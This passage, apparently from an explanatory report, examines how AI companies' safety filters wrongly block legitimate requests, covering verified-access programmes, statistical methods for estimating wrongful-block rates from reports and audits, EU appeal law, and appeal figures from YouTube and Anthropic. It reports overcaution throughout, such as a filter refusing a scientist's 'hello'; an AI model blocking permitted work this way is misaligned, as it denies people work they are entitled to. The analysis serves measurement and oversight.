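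Cybersecurity approval does not change the biology filter. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding support for scientists* that researchers in biology and chemistry would remain limited to Opus-class models while the company developed an access programme with the US government. It has since opened the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology settings.

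According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so the main difference for a verified user is the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The average effect on this test was small, but it would be far larger for a virologist whose whole project falls in the restricted area.

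### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in early 2026. Developers whose requests had been rerouted from GPT-5.3-Codex to a weaker model could regain access by verifying their identity. OpenAI hoped that very few users would need to join.

The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue accepts individuals and organisations and covers defensive work such as malware analysis. Daybreak Red accepts only organisations and covers advanced security assessments. It also gives access to specialised cybersecurity models, but the strongest, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval. Individuals applying for Blue must be adults on a paid plan, verify their identity, and protect their account with a physical security key. Even after approval, someone has to enable Daybreak for the request before the filter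 loosens.

The models a tier covers can matter as much as approval. In late November 2026, OpenAI offered Blue users reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but kept the standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Reduced refusals on those required Red, which individuals cannot apply for, so an independent researcher could pass every check and still face the standard filter on OpenAI's newest models. Anthropic, by contrast, includes Mythos 5.2 in the tier open to individuals.

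### Delay, identity documents and exclusion

The engineer who complained about Claude Code had read Anthropic's requirements and objected to the wait of several business days. In October Anthropic aimed to respond within seven business days, and by December it had cut the target for Defense Access to two. Two days is still a long time for someone with a live flaw to fix, although users wait only once, not for every request. Red-team applicants wait longer, but Anthropic gives them lower-tier access in the meantime if they qualify. It sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews every applicant in depth with the US government.

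The engineer also doubted that Anthropic would keep a passport or ID card safe. According to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks*, a company called Persona holds the documents, and Anthropic can consult them for appeals and similar reviews but does not train models on them. This keeps the documents off Anthropic's systems, but they could still leak from Persona.

The companies want proof of identity because the text of a request can't establish who is asking. OpenAI's *Trusted access for life sciences* says its checks help separate credible users from "actors without a legitimate scientific need". A passport is weak evidence of legitimate need, since it shows who people are and not what they intend. It is probably more useful for discouraging misuse and stopping banned users from returning under another name. Evidence about an applicant's work is more informative but harder for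 newcomers to provide. For example, a small security-testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year to get Red Team Access.

The engineer also complained that applicants lose any exemption from data retention. This is only partly true, because some organisations can keep theirs. A small company without an exemption must let Anthropic retain its security work, which may describe flaws the company has not yet fixed.

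Some legitimate users will not get access. Anthropic may turn down organisations whose main business isn't defensive, or whose governments could force them to hand over access. It is also more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff cannot override a failed identity check or explain why it failed. In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "create high friction for some researchers".

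The companies also make mistakes. Anthropic said in July that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants. OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue users while correcting a technical problem in its verification process. It apologised, but the users had to reapply under the current requirements with no guarantee of approval.

The engineer's broadest objection was that criminals never ask for approval, because they can use freely available models with the safeguards removed. This is persuasive for the one-line fix, since GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, confirmed the flaw, helped the engineer fix it and verified the result. The objection is weaker where a restricted model can do something that no freely available model can. Anthropic gives this as its reason for restricting Fable 5 in biology.

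Both companies warn that approved users may still run into blocks on legitimate work. Reports of these blocks are easier to sort because the company has already checked who the user is and what work they do. The reviewer mainly has to confirm that the looser settings were on and that the request fell within the approved tier. If both are true, the block was a software fault or a misclassification.

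## Estimating the wrongful-block rate from reports

Once reviewers have labelled the reports, the company knows how many concern wrongful blocks. It still doesn't know how many wrongly blocked users never complained, so it can't work out the filter's error rate from the reports alone.

### Why counting reports is not enough

The number of valid reports depends on two quantities:

Valid reports = wrongful blocks × reporting rate

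The number of valid reports equals the number of wrongful blocks multiplied by the share that users report, and the company sees only the result. The hypothetical filter from the first section wrongly blocks about 10,000 requests a day. If users report 2% of those blocks, the company receives about 200 valid reports. It would receive the same number from a filter with 5,000 wrongful blocks and a 4% reporting rate. If a company halved its wrongful blocks and made the report button easier to find in the same update, the number of reports might not change.

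The share of reports that prove valid is misleading too. If 10% of the 950 rightly blocked requests lead to a report, there are 95 invalid reports alongside the 200 valid ones, so 68% of reports are valid even though 91% of blocks are wrongful. The two figures differ because rightly blocked users in this example complain five times as often as wrongly blocked ones. If both groups complained at 2%, there would be only 19 invalid reports, and the valid share would match the true 91%. An overturn rate has the same weakness, since it covers only decisions that someone appealed.

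The company also knows that the filter blocked 10,950 requests in total, but it still can't work out how many of those blocks were wrongful. It has 200 valid reports and 95 invalid ones, and three numbers are unknown: the number of wrongful blocks and the reporting rates for wrongful and correct blocks. The figures fit 10,000 wrongful blocks with reporting rates of 2% and 10%, respectively, but they fit 5,000 wrongful blocks equally well, with rates of 4% and 1.6%. Collecting reports for another month would not help, because the new data would also fit both explanations.

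### Who gives feedback, and how often

Most users of AI products never rate an answer. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports that 0.5% to 5% of interactions in commercial deployments receive explicit feedback, with rates 10 to 30 times as high for some topics as for others. In one deployment, a simple average of the ratings gave an estimate of 34% satisfactory answers, while the corrected estimate was 83%. These figures come from an earlier publication on the same correction method, so they are not independent evidence that it works.

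Pan's *Why Your Thumbs-Down Data Is Lying to You* gives a similar range of 1% to 3%, without a source. Pan says the people who click are mostly heavy users who feel invested in the product and frustrated users who have just hit a serious failure. Users who quietly work around a problem leave no rating.

People also give feedback in the conversation itself, for instance by rephrasing a question or pointing out a mistake. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such messages in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback. They found that refusals made up about 2.5% of the sampled answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat. Refusals were about as common among answers that drew negative feedback as among answers chosen at random, so users do not seem to have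 complained about refusals more than about other answers.

That finding concerns refusals by older chat models, and none of these studies measured how often people report a block by a safety filter. The reporting rate could be higher than for ordinary answers, because a block can stop someone's work, or lower, because a user who gets a usable answer from the fallback model has little reason to complain. The 2% in the example is a plausible guess.

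### When some groups report more than others

An overall reporting rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that the invented filter's wrongful blocks fall on two groups of users:

| | Developers | People with health questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Reporting rate | 6% | 0.29% | 2% |
| Valid reports | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Share of wrongful blocks | 30% | 70% | 100% |
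| Share of valid reports | 90% | 10% | 100% |

Developers suffer 30% of the wrongful blocks and send 90% of the valid reports. Their reporting rate is 21 times that of other users, which is within the range that Morandi and Viswanathan give for different topics. Developers might report more because they work with the tool all day, are used to filing bug reports, and have a command for doing so in front of them. Someone asking about a blood test may not know that a filter exists. If the company fixed whatever drew the most reports, it would spend its time on the filter's errors on coding requests and leave most of the wrongful blocks in place.

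Reports can also be a misleading measure of progress. Suppose the invented company cut wrongful blocks on health questions by 85%, from 7,000 to 1,050, matching the drop in biology fallbacks after Anthropic's August 2026 update. Total wrongful blocks would fall by about 60%, to 4,050. Valid reports would fall only from 200 to 183, so the company might conclude that its update had achieved little.

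Reports instead overstate a change that affects developers. If a stricter cybersecurity classifier, like the one Anthropic introduced in July 2026, raised the invented filter's wrongful blocks on developers by half, to 4,500, total wrongful blocks would rise by 15% but reports would rise by 45%.

### Auditing a random sample

The company can get around unequal reporting by drawing blocks at random and reviewing them whether or not anyone complained. Suppose that reviewers examine 400 of the day's 10,950 blocks and find that 364, or 91%, are wrongful. The margin of error at 95% confidence is:

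1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 / 400) ≈ 0.028

The true share is therefore probably within about 3 percentage points of 91%. Across all 10,950 blocks, this gives about 9,965 wrongful ones, plus or minus 300. To get the wrongful-block rate, the company divides this estimate by the number of permitted requests. It doesn't know that number exactly, but forbidden requests are so rare that the total of 10,000,000 is close enough. The rate comes to about 0.1%. The company can also estimate the reporting rate by dividing the 200 valid reports by 9,965, which gives 2%.

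Four hundred reviews are enough to estimate the overall rate but not the rates for small groups. A group that accounts for 1% of blocks would contribute only about four cases to the sample. The company could instead review a fixed number of blocks from each group, say 200, and then weight the results by each group's share of all blocks. Halving the margin of error for any group takes four times as many reviews.

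Reviewers' mistakes can matter more than sample size. If reviewers mislabel 5% of wrongful blocks and 5% of correct ones, the audit will on average find that 86.9% of blocks were wrongful instead of 91%. That 4.1-point error is larger than the 3-point margin, and reviewing more blocks would not reduce it. Reviewers also shouldn't know which blocks users reported, since a complaint might sway them.

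An audit can only include requests that the company still has and may read, so on most Anthropic models it would leave out organisations with zero data retention. If those organisations do more security work than other customers, an audit of everyone else will give the wrong error rate for the filter on security work.

### Weighting the reports

With an audit in hand, the company can correct the reports for unequal reporting. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, a standard tool in survey statistics, counts each case as 1 divided by its chance of entering the data. A developer's report counts as 1 / 0.06, or about 17 wrongful blocks. A report about a health question counts as about 350. The total is:

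180 / 0.06 + 20 / 0.00286 ≈ 3,000 + 7,000 = 10,000

The company learns nothing new about the total from this, because the reporting rates came from the audit. The weights are more useful for questions that the audit is too small to answer. Suppose that 60 of the developers' reports concern debugging and 10 of the health reports concern lab results. After weighting, debugging accounts for about 1,000 wrongful blocks and lab results for about 3,500, even though debugging has six times as many reports.

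The second figure is right only if people with lab results report wrongful blocks as often as other people with health questions. They may well report more often, because they are worried and want a good answer quickly. If they report 1% of their wrongful blocks, their 10 reports represent 1,000 blocks, and the two problems are the same size. Weighting corrects for differences in reporting rates between the groups the company has defined, but not within them.

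Morandi and Viswanathan measured how much ratings can mislead when dissatisfied users are more likely to respond. They took 20,000 AI answers that GPT-4 had already scored, about 62% of them as good, and simulated users who rated only some of them. When the chance of a rating depended only on the topic, weighting by each topic's response rate gave an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the true share of good answers. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied users asking about the same topic, the estimate was 26% from the raw ratings and 38% from the weighted ratings, which was still about 25 points too low.

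The paper's own method adds the assumptions that satisfied users rate about 7% of answers and that dissatisfied users respond about two and a half times as often, with room for variation around both figures. It estimated that 55% of answers were good, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. The interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions of the simulation. However, the test was favourable because the simulation drew satisfied users' response rates from between 2% and 12%, a range centred on the 7% that the method assumes.

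The method needs no labels for individual conversations, so a company could use it when no one is allowed to read them. If reviewers can read them, a random audit is far more precise. The method's interval was 34 points wide, compared with about 6 points for an audit of 400 blocks.

The company could also use the weights to estimate errors on days without an audit, but the estimates would be rough. If the health group sends an average of 20 reports a day, the daily count will usually vary between about 11 and 29 by chance alone. At 350 wrongful blocks per report, the estimate would range from about 3,900 to 10,200 wrongful blocks. The reporting rates will also change when the company redesigns the report button or people learn about it from a news story, so the company needs to repeat the audit from time to time.

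### A check by capture-recapture

The company can also compare the two sources case by case. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If 2% of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about 2% of all the fish in the lake.

Here the valid reports are the first catch and the audit is the second. Suppose that users had also reported 7 of the 364 wrongful blocks in the audit. The estimated total is then:

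364 × 200 / 7 = 10,400

This is close to the true figure of 10,000, but partly by luck. With 6 matches the estimate would be about 12,100, and with 8 it would be 9,100. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives the Chapman estimator, a version of the formula that is less biased in small samples, along with a formula for its variance. With the original counts, the Chapman estimate is about 9,170 with a standard error of nearly 3,000, so a simple 95% interval runs from about 3,400 to 15,000. The audit alone was accurate to within about 300.

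The calculation also depends on four assumptions. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap*, which describes a free tool for such estimates, lists them: the population stays the same between the two catches, no marks get lost, the catches are independent, and every member has the same chance of capture. User reports violate the last assumption because some users are more likely to report than others. A random audit solves this problem because it gives every block the same chance of selection, including blocks on people who never complain.

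Comparing two sets of voluntary reports would give a much less accurate estimate. Suppose the company compared its 200 valid reports with 200 from a public bug tracker, and that developers and people with health questions used the tracker at the same unequal rates as the report button. About 11 blocks would appear in both sets, nearly all from developers. The formula would give about 3,600 wrongful blocks, which is too low because people with health questions are almost absent from both sets.

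Lyles, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics*, proposed adding a random sample, which they call an "anchor stream", to voluntary testing for diseases such as COVID-19. In a retirement home, for example, staff would test residents who volunteer, then test a random selection of residents after the voluntary session closes. The random tests come second because people who know they will be tested anyway might not volunteer. A company should likewise not contact users about audited blocks until they have had time to report them.

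Doerfler and colleagues adapted the design for voluntary sources that record only confirmed cases. They applied it to breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area, combining hospital reports of recurrences with a review of 200 randomly chosen patients' records. Wrongful blocks pose a similar problem, since users may stay silent either because the block was correct or because they didn't bother to report it.

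Lyles and colleagues' estimator counts the known cases directly and uses the random sample only for the rest. In the invented filter, the 200 valid reports leave 10,750 other blocks. The audit covered 393 of these and found 357 wrongful, which suggests about 9,765 wrongful blocks among the 10,750. Adding the 200 reported cases gives 9,965, still with a margin of error of about 300. The reports hardly improve the estimate because they cover only 2% of a very common error. In Lyles and colleagues' simulations, voluntary tests greatly improved the estimate because the volunteers included more than half of all cases of a fairly rare disease.

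Capture-recapture is therefore most useful to the company as a check on its record-keeping. If staff failed to match two of the seven reports to their blocks, the estimate would rise from 10,400 to 14,560. Staff are likely to miss matches when reports arrive without a request identifier. If repeated audits kept producing estimates well above the audit's own total, missed matches would be an obvious possible cause.

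### Verification bias and selective labels

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they evaluate a screening test, because doctors mostly biopsy patients with abnormal results. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example with 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Imaging finds an abnormality in 100 patients, and biopsies of 75 of them find 50 cancers. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

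That figure is too high because it leaves out most of the patients with normal scans. The statisticians Begg and Greenes proposed scaling the biopsy results in each group up to the whole group. If 50 of 75 biopsies in the abnormal group found cancer, the whole group of 100 probably had about 67 cases. If 5 of 40 biopsies in the normal group found cancer, the whole group of 400 probably had about 50. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

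The correction assumes that the test result alone determined who had a biopsy. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a test's predictive value, which corresponds to a filter's precision, stays unbiased under that condition but becomes biased if doctors also consider other information about the patient. User reports don't meet the condition because the decision to complain depends on who the user is and how badly the block affected them. As a result, 68% of the reports in the example are valid when 91% of the blocks are wrongful. A random audit meets the condition because neither the user nor the reviewer chooses which blocks to check.

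Misses are much harder to estimate. People whose forbidden requests get through have no reason to report it, so the company would have to audit requests that the filter allowed. The hypothetical filter catches 95% of forbidden requests and misses 50, which are among the nearly 10,000,000 requests it allows. An audit of 10,000 allowed requests would most likely find no misses, and the company would conclude that the filter catches everything. If the audit found one, the company would estimate about 1,000 misses in total, and its estimate of the share caught would drop from 100% to about 50%.

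Cronin and Vickers warn about this problem, giving an example in which finding one missed cancer instead of two raises a scan's corrected catch rate from 77% to 87%. A random audit of blocks can therefore measure wrongful blocks well, but any practical-sized audit of allowed requests gives very little information about harmful requests the filter missed.

Computer scientists study a related difficulty called selective labels. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, give the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Similarly, a bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes new methods for the problem and explains that it arises because the data for judging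 a new system came from the system it would replace.

If a company keeps the text of blocked requests and lets a reviewer read it, the reviewer can decide whether the policy allowed each request. The company doesn't need to let the requests through to find out, so it needs far less statistical modelling than a bank, which has no repayment records for the loans it rejected.

The audit still can't show how many dual-use requests came from people with harmful aims, because the reviewer can't see what the user would have asked next or done with the answer. D'Amour's point also applies when the company replaces its classifier. All existing reports concern requests that the old version blocked, so if the new version wrongly blocks a different kind of request, neither those reports nor an audit of the old blocks will reveal it.

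### Finding errors that nobody reports

A random audit of 400 cases shows how common wrongful blocks are, but it may be too small to show what all the different kinds have in common. Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to look for patterns across far more conversations without having people read them. A language model summarised each conversation, leaving out private details. Software grouped similar summaries, and a model gave each group a title and description. For ordinary research, the system discarded groups with too few users, and another model removed descriptions that still contained private information.

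The team used Clio to test Anthropic's safety classifiers of the time on a random sample of conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. For each group of conversations, the team compared the average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Groups with many flags and low ratings were likely to contain false positives.

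The classifiers wrongly flagged several kinds of harmless request. They often flagged people who wanted help with a résumé, perhaps because résumés are full of personal details and the policy bans tracking people. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security or networking, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, which list weapons, attacks and damage. The method did not rely on complaints, so it could find errors affecting people who never report them.

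Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations this way at $48.81, so analysing the invented filter's 10,950 daily blocks would cost about $5. A company could group all of its blocks every day and have reviewers look only at the groups that seem harmless.

Clio is less suited to measuring an error rate. The study treated the model's ratings as the truth, so it would miss any error that both the model and the classifiers made. A low rating also doesn't prove that the policy allowed a request. The published results left out business customers, who may do much of the security and laboratory work that today's filters block. Clio is built to find patterns across many conversations, so it can miss a rare error, even a serious one. Tamkin and colleagues treat its output as leads for further investigation.

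Later research has concentrated on Clio's privacy protections, which rely on models following instructions to leave out private details. This is hard to guarantee. *Urania* (2025) explores whether a similar system can offer differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal about any one person. *CanaryBench* (2026) tests whether private details leak into the descriptions of groups, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract them. Stronger protection is likely to make small groups harder to see. This is a drawback for a safety filter, because a new kind of wrongful block may at first affect only a few people.

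### What unweighted reports do well

Reports are a poor measure of how often a filter errs, but they can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to look for. Suppose a new fault in the hypothetical filter wrongly blocks 20 developers' requests a day, or 140 a week. If the company audits 400 random blocks each week, the sample has about a 50% chance of including any of them, and a reviewer who sees a single case may not recognise a pattern. At a reporting rate of 6%, about eight developers would report the fault in the same week. If the fault affected health questions instead, the company would probably receive no reports about it that week.

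Users can also notice mistakes that a model would overlook. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions. One kind of error removed a crucial detail, such as the condition limiting a database command to inactive accounts, so that the command would delete every user. Models then tried to improve the answers, with or without simulated user feedback. Simulated feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 43% to 78% for a small model and from 86% to 96% for a larger one. With feedback from 1,000 real conversations, the shares rose from 26% to 53% and from 70% to 89%, respectively.

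The team also asked a stronger model to compare the two versions of each answer. In real conversations where only the version with feedback had solved the problem, the stronger model preferred that version just 54% of the time for the small model's answers and 34% for the larger model's. The results for real conversations are less certain than those for planted errors, because human reviewers often disagreed with the automated measure of whether a problem had been solved. But they are another reason not to leave the audit of a safety filter entirely to another model, since a user's complaint may be the first sign of an error that the auditing model and the filter share.

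Not every complaint points to an error that affects other people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge which pieces of real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it selected 48%. Much of the rest was personal, such as a user's comment that the pasta recipe they had asked for should be vegan. Reports about filters probably include fewer matters of taste, but many will be objections to the policy.

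Reports can also reveal a sudden change, even when the company doesn't know the reporting rate. If the invented filter normally draws about 200 valid reports a day, chance alone will rarely push the number above 230. A jump to 300 means that either the filter or users' willingness to report has changed. The company can check whether the filter has changed by looking at its own count of blocks, but the count won't show what went wrong, whereas a good report might. According to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling reported that Fable 5's filter fired at the start of nearly every session, including one in which the scientist had typed only "hello!". The scientist added that Claude had not yet read any files or used any tools, which ruled out several possible causes.

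## What appeals on online platforms show

Video and social media platforms have handled disputes over automated decisions for much longer than AI companies, and they publish figures on a much larger scale. Most of these figures count appeals. Each appeal calls for an answer, so the company can record the outcome and calculate an overturn rate, the share of appeals that end in a reversal.

### The procedure in EU law

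The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out an appeals procedure for online platforms (Council of the EU, 2022). A nurse could use it, for example, if a video platform deleted their clip about treating wounds because an automated tool had classed it as gore.

Under Article 17, the platform has to send the nurse a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the law or contract term the clip supposedly broke, and how to challenge the decision. This article applies to all hosting services, which store information for their users.

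Article 20 then gives the nurse at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds to believe the clip was within the rules, the platform must restore it without undue delay. It must also explain its decision, and qualified staff must supervise the process, so software can't decide complaints alone.

If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the nurse take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide. The nurse pays little or nothing, and if the platform loses, it pays all the body's fees. But the ruling does not bind the platform, so the nurse could win and still have to go to court to get the clip back.

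Companies also have to publish how many complaints they receive, how many decisions they reverse, and the median time they take to decide a complaint. For automated tools, Article 15 requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". An AI company that published such indicators for its safety filters would give outsiders more useful information than a count of complaints. However, the law covers only part of what AI companies do.

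### How far the law reaches AI chat

Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as hosting services that also make users' information available to the public. A private chatbot conversation is not made available to the public, so someone whose prompt is blocked probably has no right to complain under Article 20. Article 17 is broader and covers partial suspensions of a service, which might include a blocked prompt. But it applies only to hosting services, and it is unclear whether refusing to generate an answer restricts one.

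Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some aspects of Claude.ai. The company reports on action against accounts and on web addresses that it or its search provider blocks. It describes its prompt classifiers as protections that also apply to parts of the service outside the DSA. Anthropic reports having well under 45 million EU users, the threshold for the law's strictest duties.

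OpenAI does face those duties, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that ChatGPT's search function will need risk assessments and independent audits from January 2027, while the chat function is not separately designated. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, the decision leaves conversations largely uncovered. The decision also gives users no new right to appeal a blocked prompt, because Articles 20 and 21 apply to platforms, not search engines.

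Under OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*, users can challenge enforcement actions by email, and the company says it will reverse the action if the appeal succeeds. Anthropic lets banned users appeal through a form. Neither company publishes an overturn rate for individual prompts, so the nearest evidence comes from copyright claims, account bans and social media posts.

### Content ID and its missing disputes

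YouTube's Content ID looks for copyrighted material in uploaded videos. Rightsholders supply reference files, and the system compares a digital fingerprint of each file with every upload. A match automatically creates a claim. The rightsholder can then block the video or take its advertising revenue, and rightsholders choose the revenue for over 90% of claims.

YouTube says an uploader can dispute a copyright claim, and the rightsholder then has 30 days to release the claim or reinstate it. If the rightsholder reinstates it, the uploader can appeal, and the rightsholder has seven days to release the claim or request a formal removal of the video. An uploader who still objects can send a legal notice called a counter notification, after which the rightsholder has to start legal action to keep the video down.

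YouTube's Content ID system made over 2.2 billion copyright claims in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them and won over 65% of those disputes. The article uses the 1% figure to estimate 22 million disputes, but its more exact rates, 0.54% for automated claims and 1.13% for manual ones, imply about 12 million. At a 65% success rate, uploaders won about 7.8 million disputes, or 0.35% of all claims.

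The 2025 figures allow a more precise calculation. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives 2,502,941,368 claims and 12,840,608 disputes, of which uploaders won 67.42%:

12,840,608 × 0.6742 ≈ 8,657,000

That is again about 0.35% of all claims. This is only a rough minimum for the error rate, because some of the wins may not involve an error. If a rightsholder does not answer within 30 days, the claim expires. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021) explains that the company has counted such cases as wins for the uploader since its first copyright report. A rightsholder with thousands of disputes might let a valid claim expire because the video earns almost nothing. YouTube's published totals do not separate expired claims from claims that rightsholders chose to release. If a quarter of the 2025 wins were valid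 claims that expired, the number of proven errors would fall from 8.7 million to 6.5 million, or 0.26% of claims.

The claims that nobody disputed, about 2.49 billion in 2025, matter far more. If only 2% of them were wrong, that would be about 50 million errors, nearly six times the number of disputes that uploaders won. The dispute figures can't show whether the true share is 0.1% or 5%. If an uploader cuts the claimed song out of a video instead of disputing the claim, the case looks the same in the statistics whether the claim was right or wrong.

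The digital-rights group EFF rejected YouTube's favourable account of its early figures, arguing that users lack the time and money to lobby for improvements and have nowhere else to go. A low dispute rate could result from an accurate system or from users who have given up on disputing its decisions.

Dispute rates are also hard to compare when the claims differ in kind. YouTube reports that uploaders disputed 0.42% of automated claims and 0.97% of manual ones in the second half of 2023, and credits years of tuning for the difference. Tuning may well have helped, but rightsholders make manual claims on material that the software missed, such as a few seconds of a song, and uploaders may have better arguments in those cases.

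YouTube's full figures for the second half of 2023 show how quickly people drop out:

| Stage | Number of cases | Uploader's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 | – |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 | 66% |
| Appeals, including 94,343 that skipped the dispute stage | 179,008 | 54% |
| Counter notifications after a failed appeal | 2,996 | Not given |

Of the uploaders who lost a dispute, 94% did not appeal. An appeal is riskier than a dispute because the rightsholder can respond with a formal removal request, which can lead to a copyright strike on the uploader's channel. Of the appeals that YouTube counts as failures, 84% ended when the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video. Some of these uploaders may have had a good case but not wanted to risk a strike.

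YouTube does not judge most disputes over copyright claims, because it can't determine who owns a song or holds a licence. The rightsholder, who has a financial interest in the claim, decides whether to release it. The outcome of a dispute therefore shows only whether the rightsholder kept the claim, released it or did not respond.

### Anthropic's account bans

Anthropic makes its own decisions on appeals against account bans. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026. The company's published figures go back to the second half of 2024, for which Anthropic (2025) counted 1.1 million bans. The percentages below follow from the rounded totals:

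| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per ban | Overturn rate | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

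Between the last two six-month periods, bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold, while reversals grew about 25-fold. Banned users were no more likely to appeal than before, but those who did were about three times as likely to win.

The obvious explanation is that Anthropic made more mistakes. A company that suddenly bans eight times as many accounts may be relying on broader automated rules, which would catch more innocent users.

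The reasons for the bans may also have changed. In its figures for early 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also listed violations of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. The totals mix different kinds of decision, although the new wording does not prove that the company changed its practice. Someone banned for apparently signing up from an unsupported country may be able to disprove it with a document, which is harder for someone banned for trying to write malware.

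Such a change in the mix could explain the whole rise. Suppose that 3.3% of Usage Policy appeals still succeeded, as in late 2025, and that 30% of appeals over location or identity succeeded. If appeals over location or identity made up 27% of all appeals, the combined overturn rate would be 10.5%, even though Anthropic had become no worse at judging harmful use.

Platforms might reverse a reasonable decision after receiving new evidence. In 2026 Anthropic introduced identity checks, and Times of AI's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Verification Policy & How to Appeal* reports that some users have to pass one to get back into their accounts. If Anthropic counts these cases as reversals, the 42,000 include some people who supplied missing information.

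The reviewers may have changed too. If they were too reluctant to admit mistakes in 2025, a fairer review in 2026 would raise the overturn rate without any change in the bans. Delays can also distort the figures, because a ban reversed in January may have been appealed in December, and appeals from June may still be waiting for a decision. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* warns of slower responses than normal after a recent launch. If many of the 398,000 appeals had no decision by the end of June, the overturn rate among decided appeals was higher than 10.6%.

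Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty about the number of wrongful bans by publishing appeals and reversals for each ground of ban. The figures published so far imply 42,000 wrongful bans if every reversal corrected a mistake and nobody else was wrongly banned, but about 1.2 million if users who did not appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did. The larger estimate is probably too high if many of the banned accounts belonged to spammers who opened new ones instead of appealing, but the published figures do not rule it out.

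None of this measures how often Claude's safety filters wrongly block a prompt. A ban usually follows from a pattern of behaviour or facts about the account, so the filter could be accurate even if the bans were not, or the reverse.

### Which disputes reach a decision

Legal scholars have studied a similar problem in court verdicts. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that the cases which reach trial are not typical of all disputes. In their model, the plaintiff and the defendant each estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning, and they settle if a deal would leave both better off than a trial. Let p be the plaintiff's estimate, d the defendant's estimate, J the amount at stake, and C the total that the two sides would save by settling. They go to trial only if:

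(p − d) × J > C

Suppose that $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides $30,000 more in total than a settlement. If both think the plaintiff has a 90% chance of winning, they settle and save the $30,000. If the plaintiff puts that chance at 70% and the defendant puts it at 30%, the plaintiff expects to win $40,000 more than the defendant expects to lose. They go to court because this gap is larger than the $30,000 a settlement would save.

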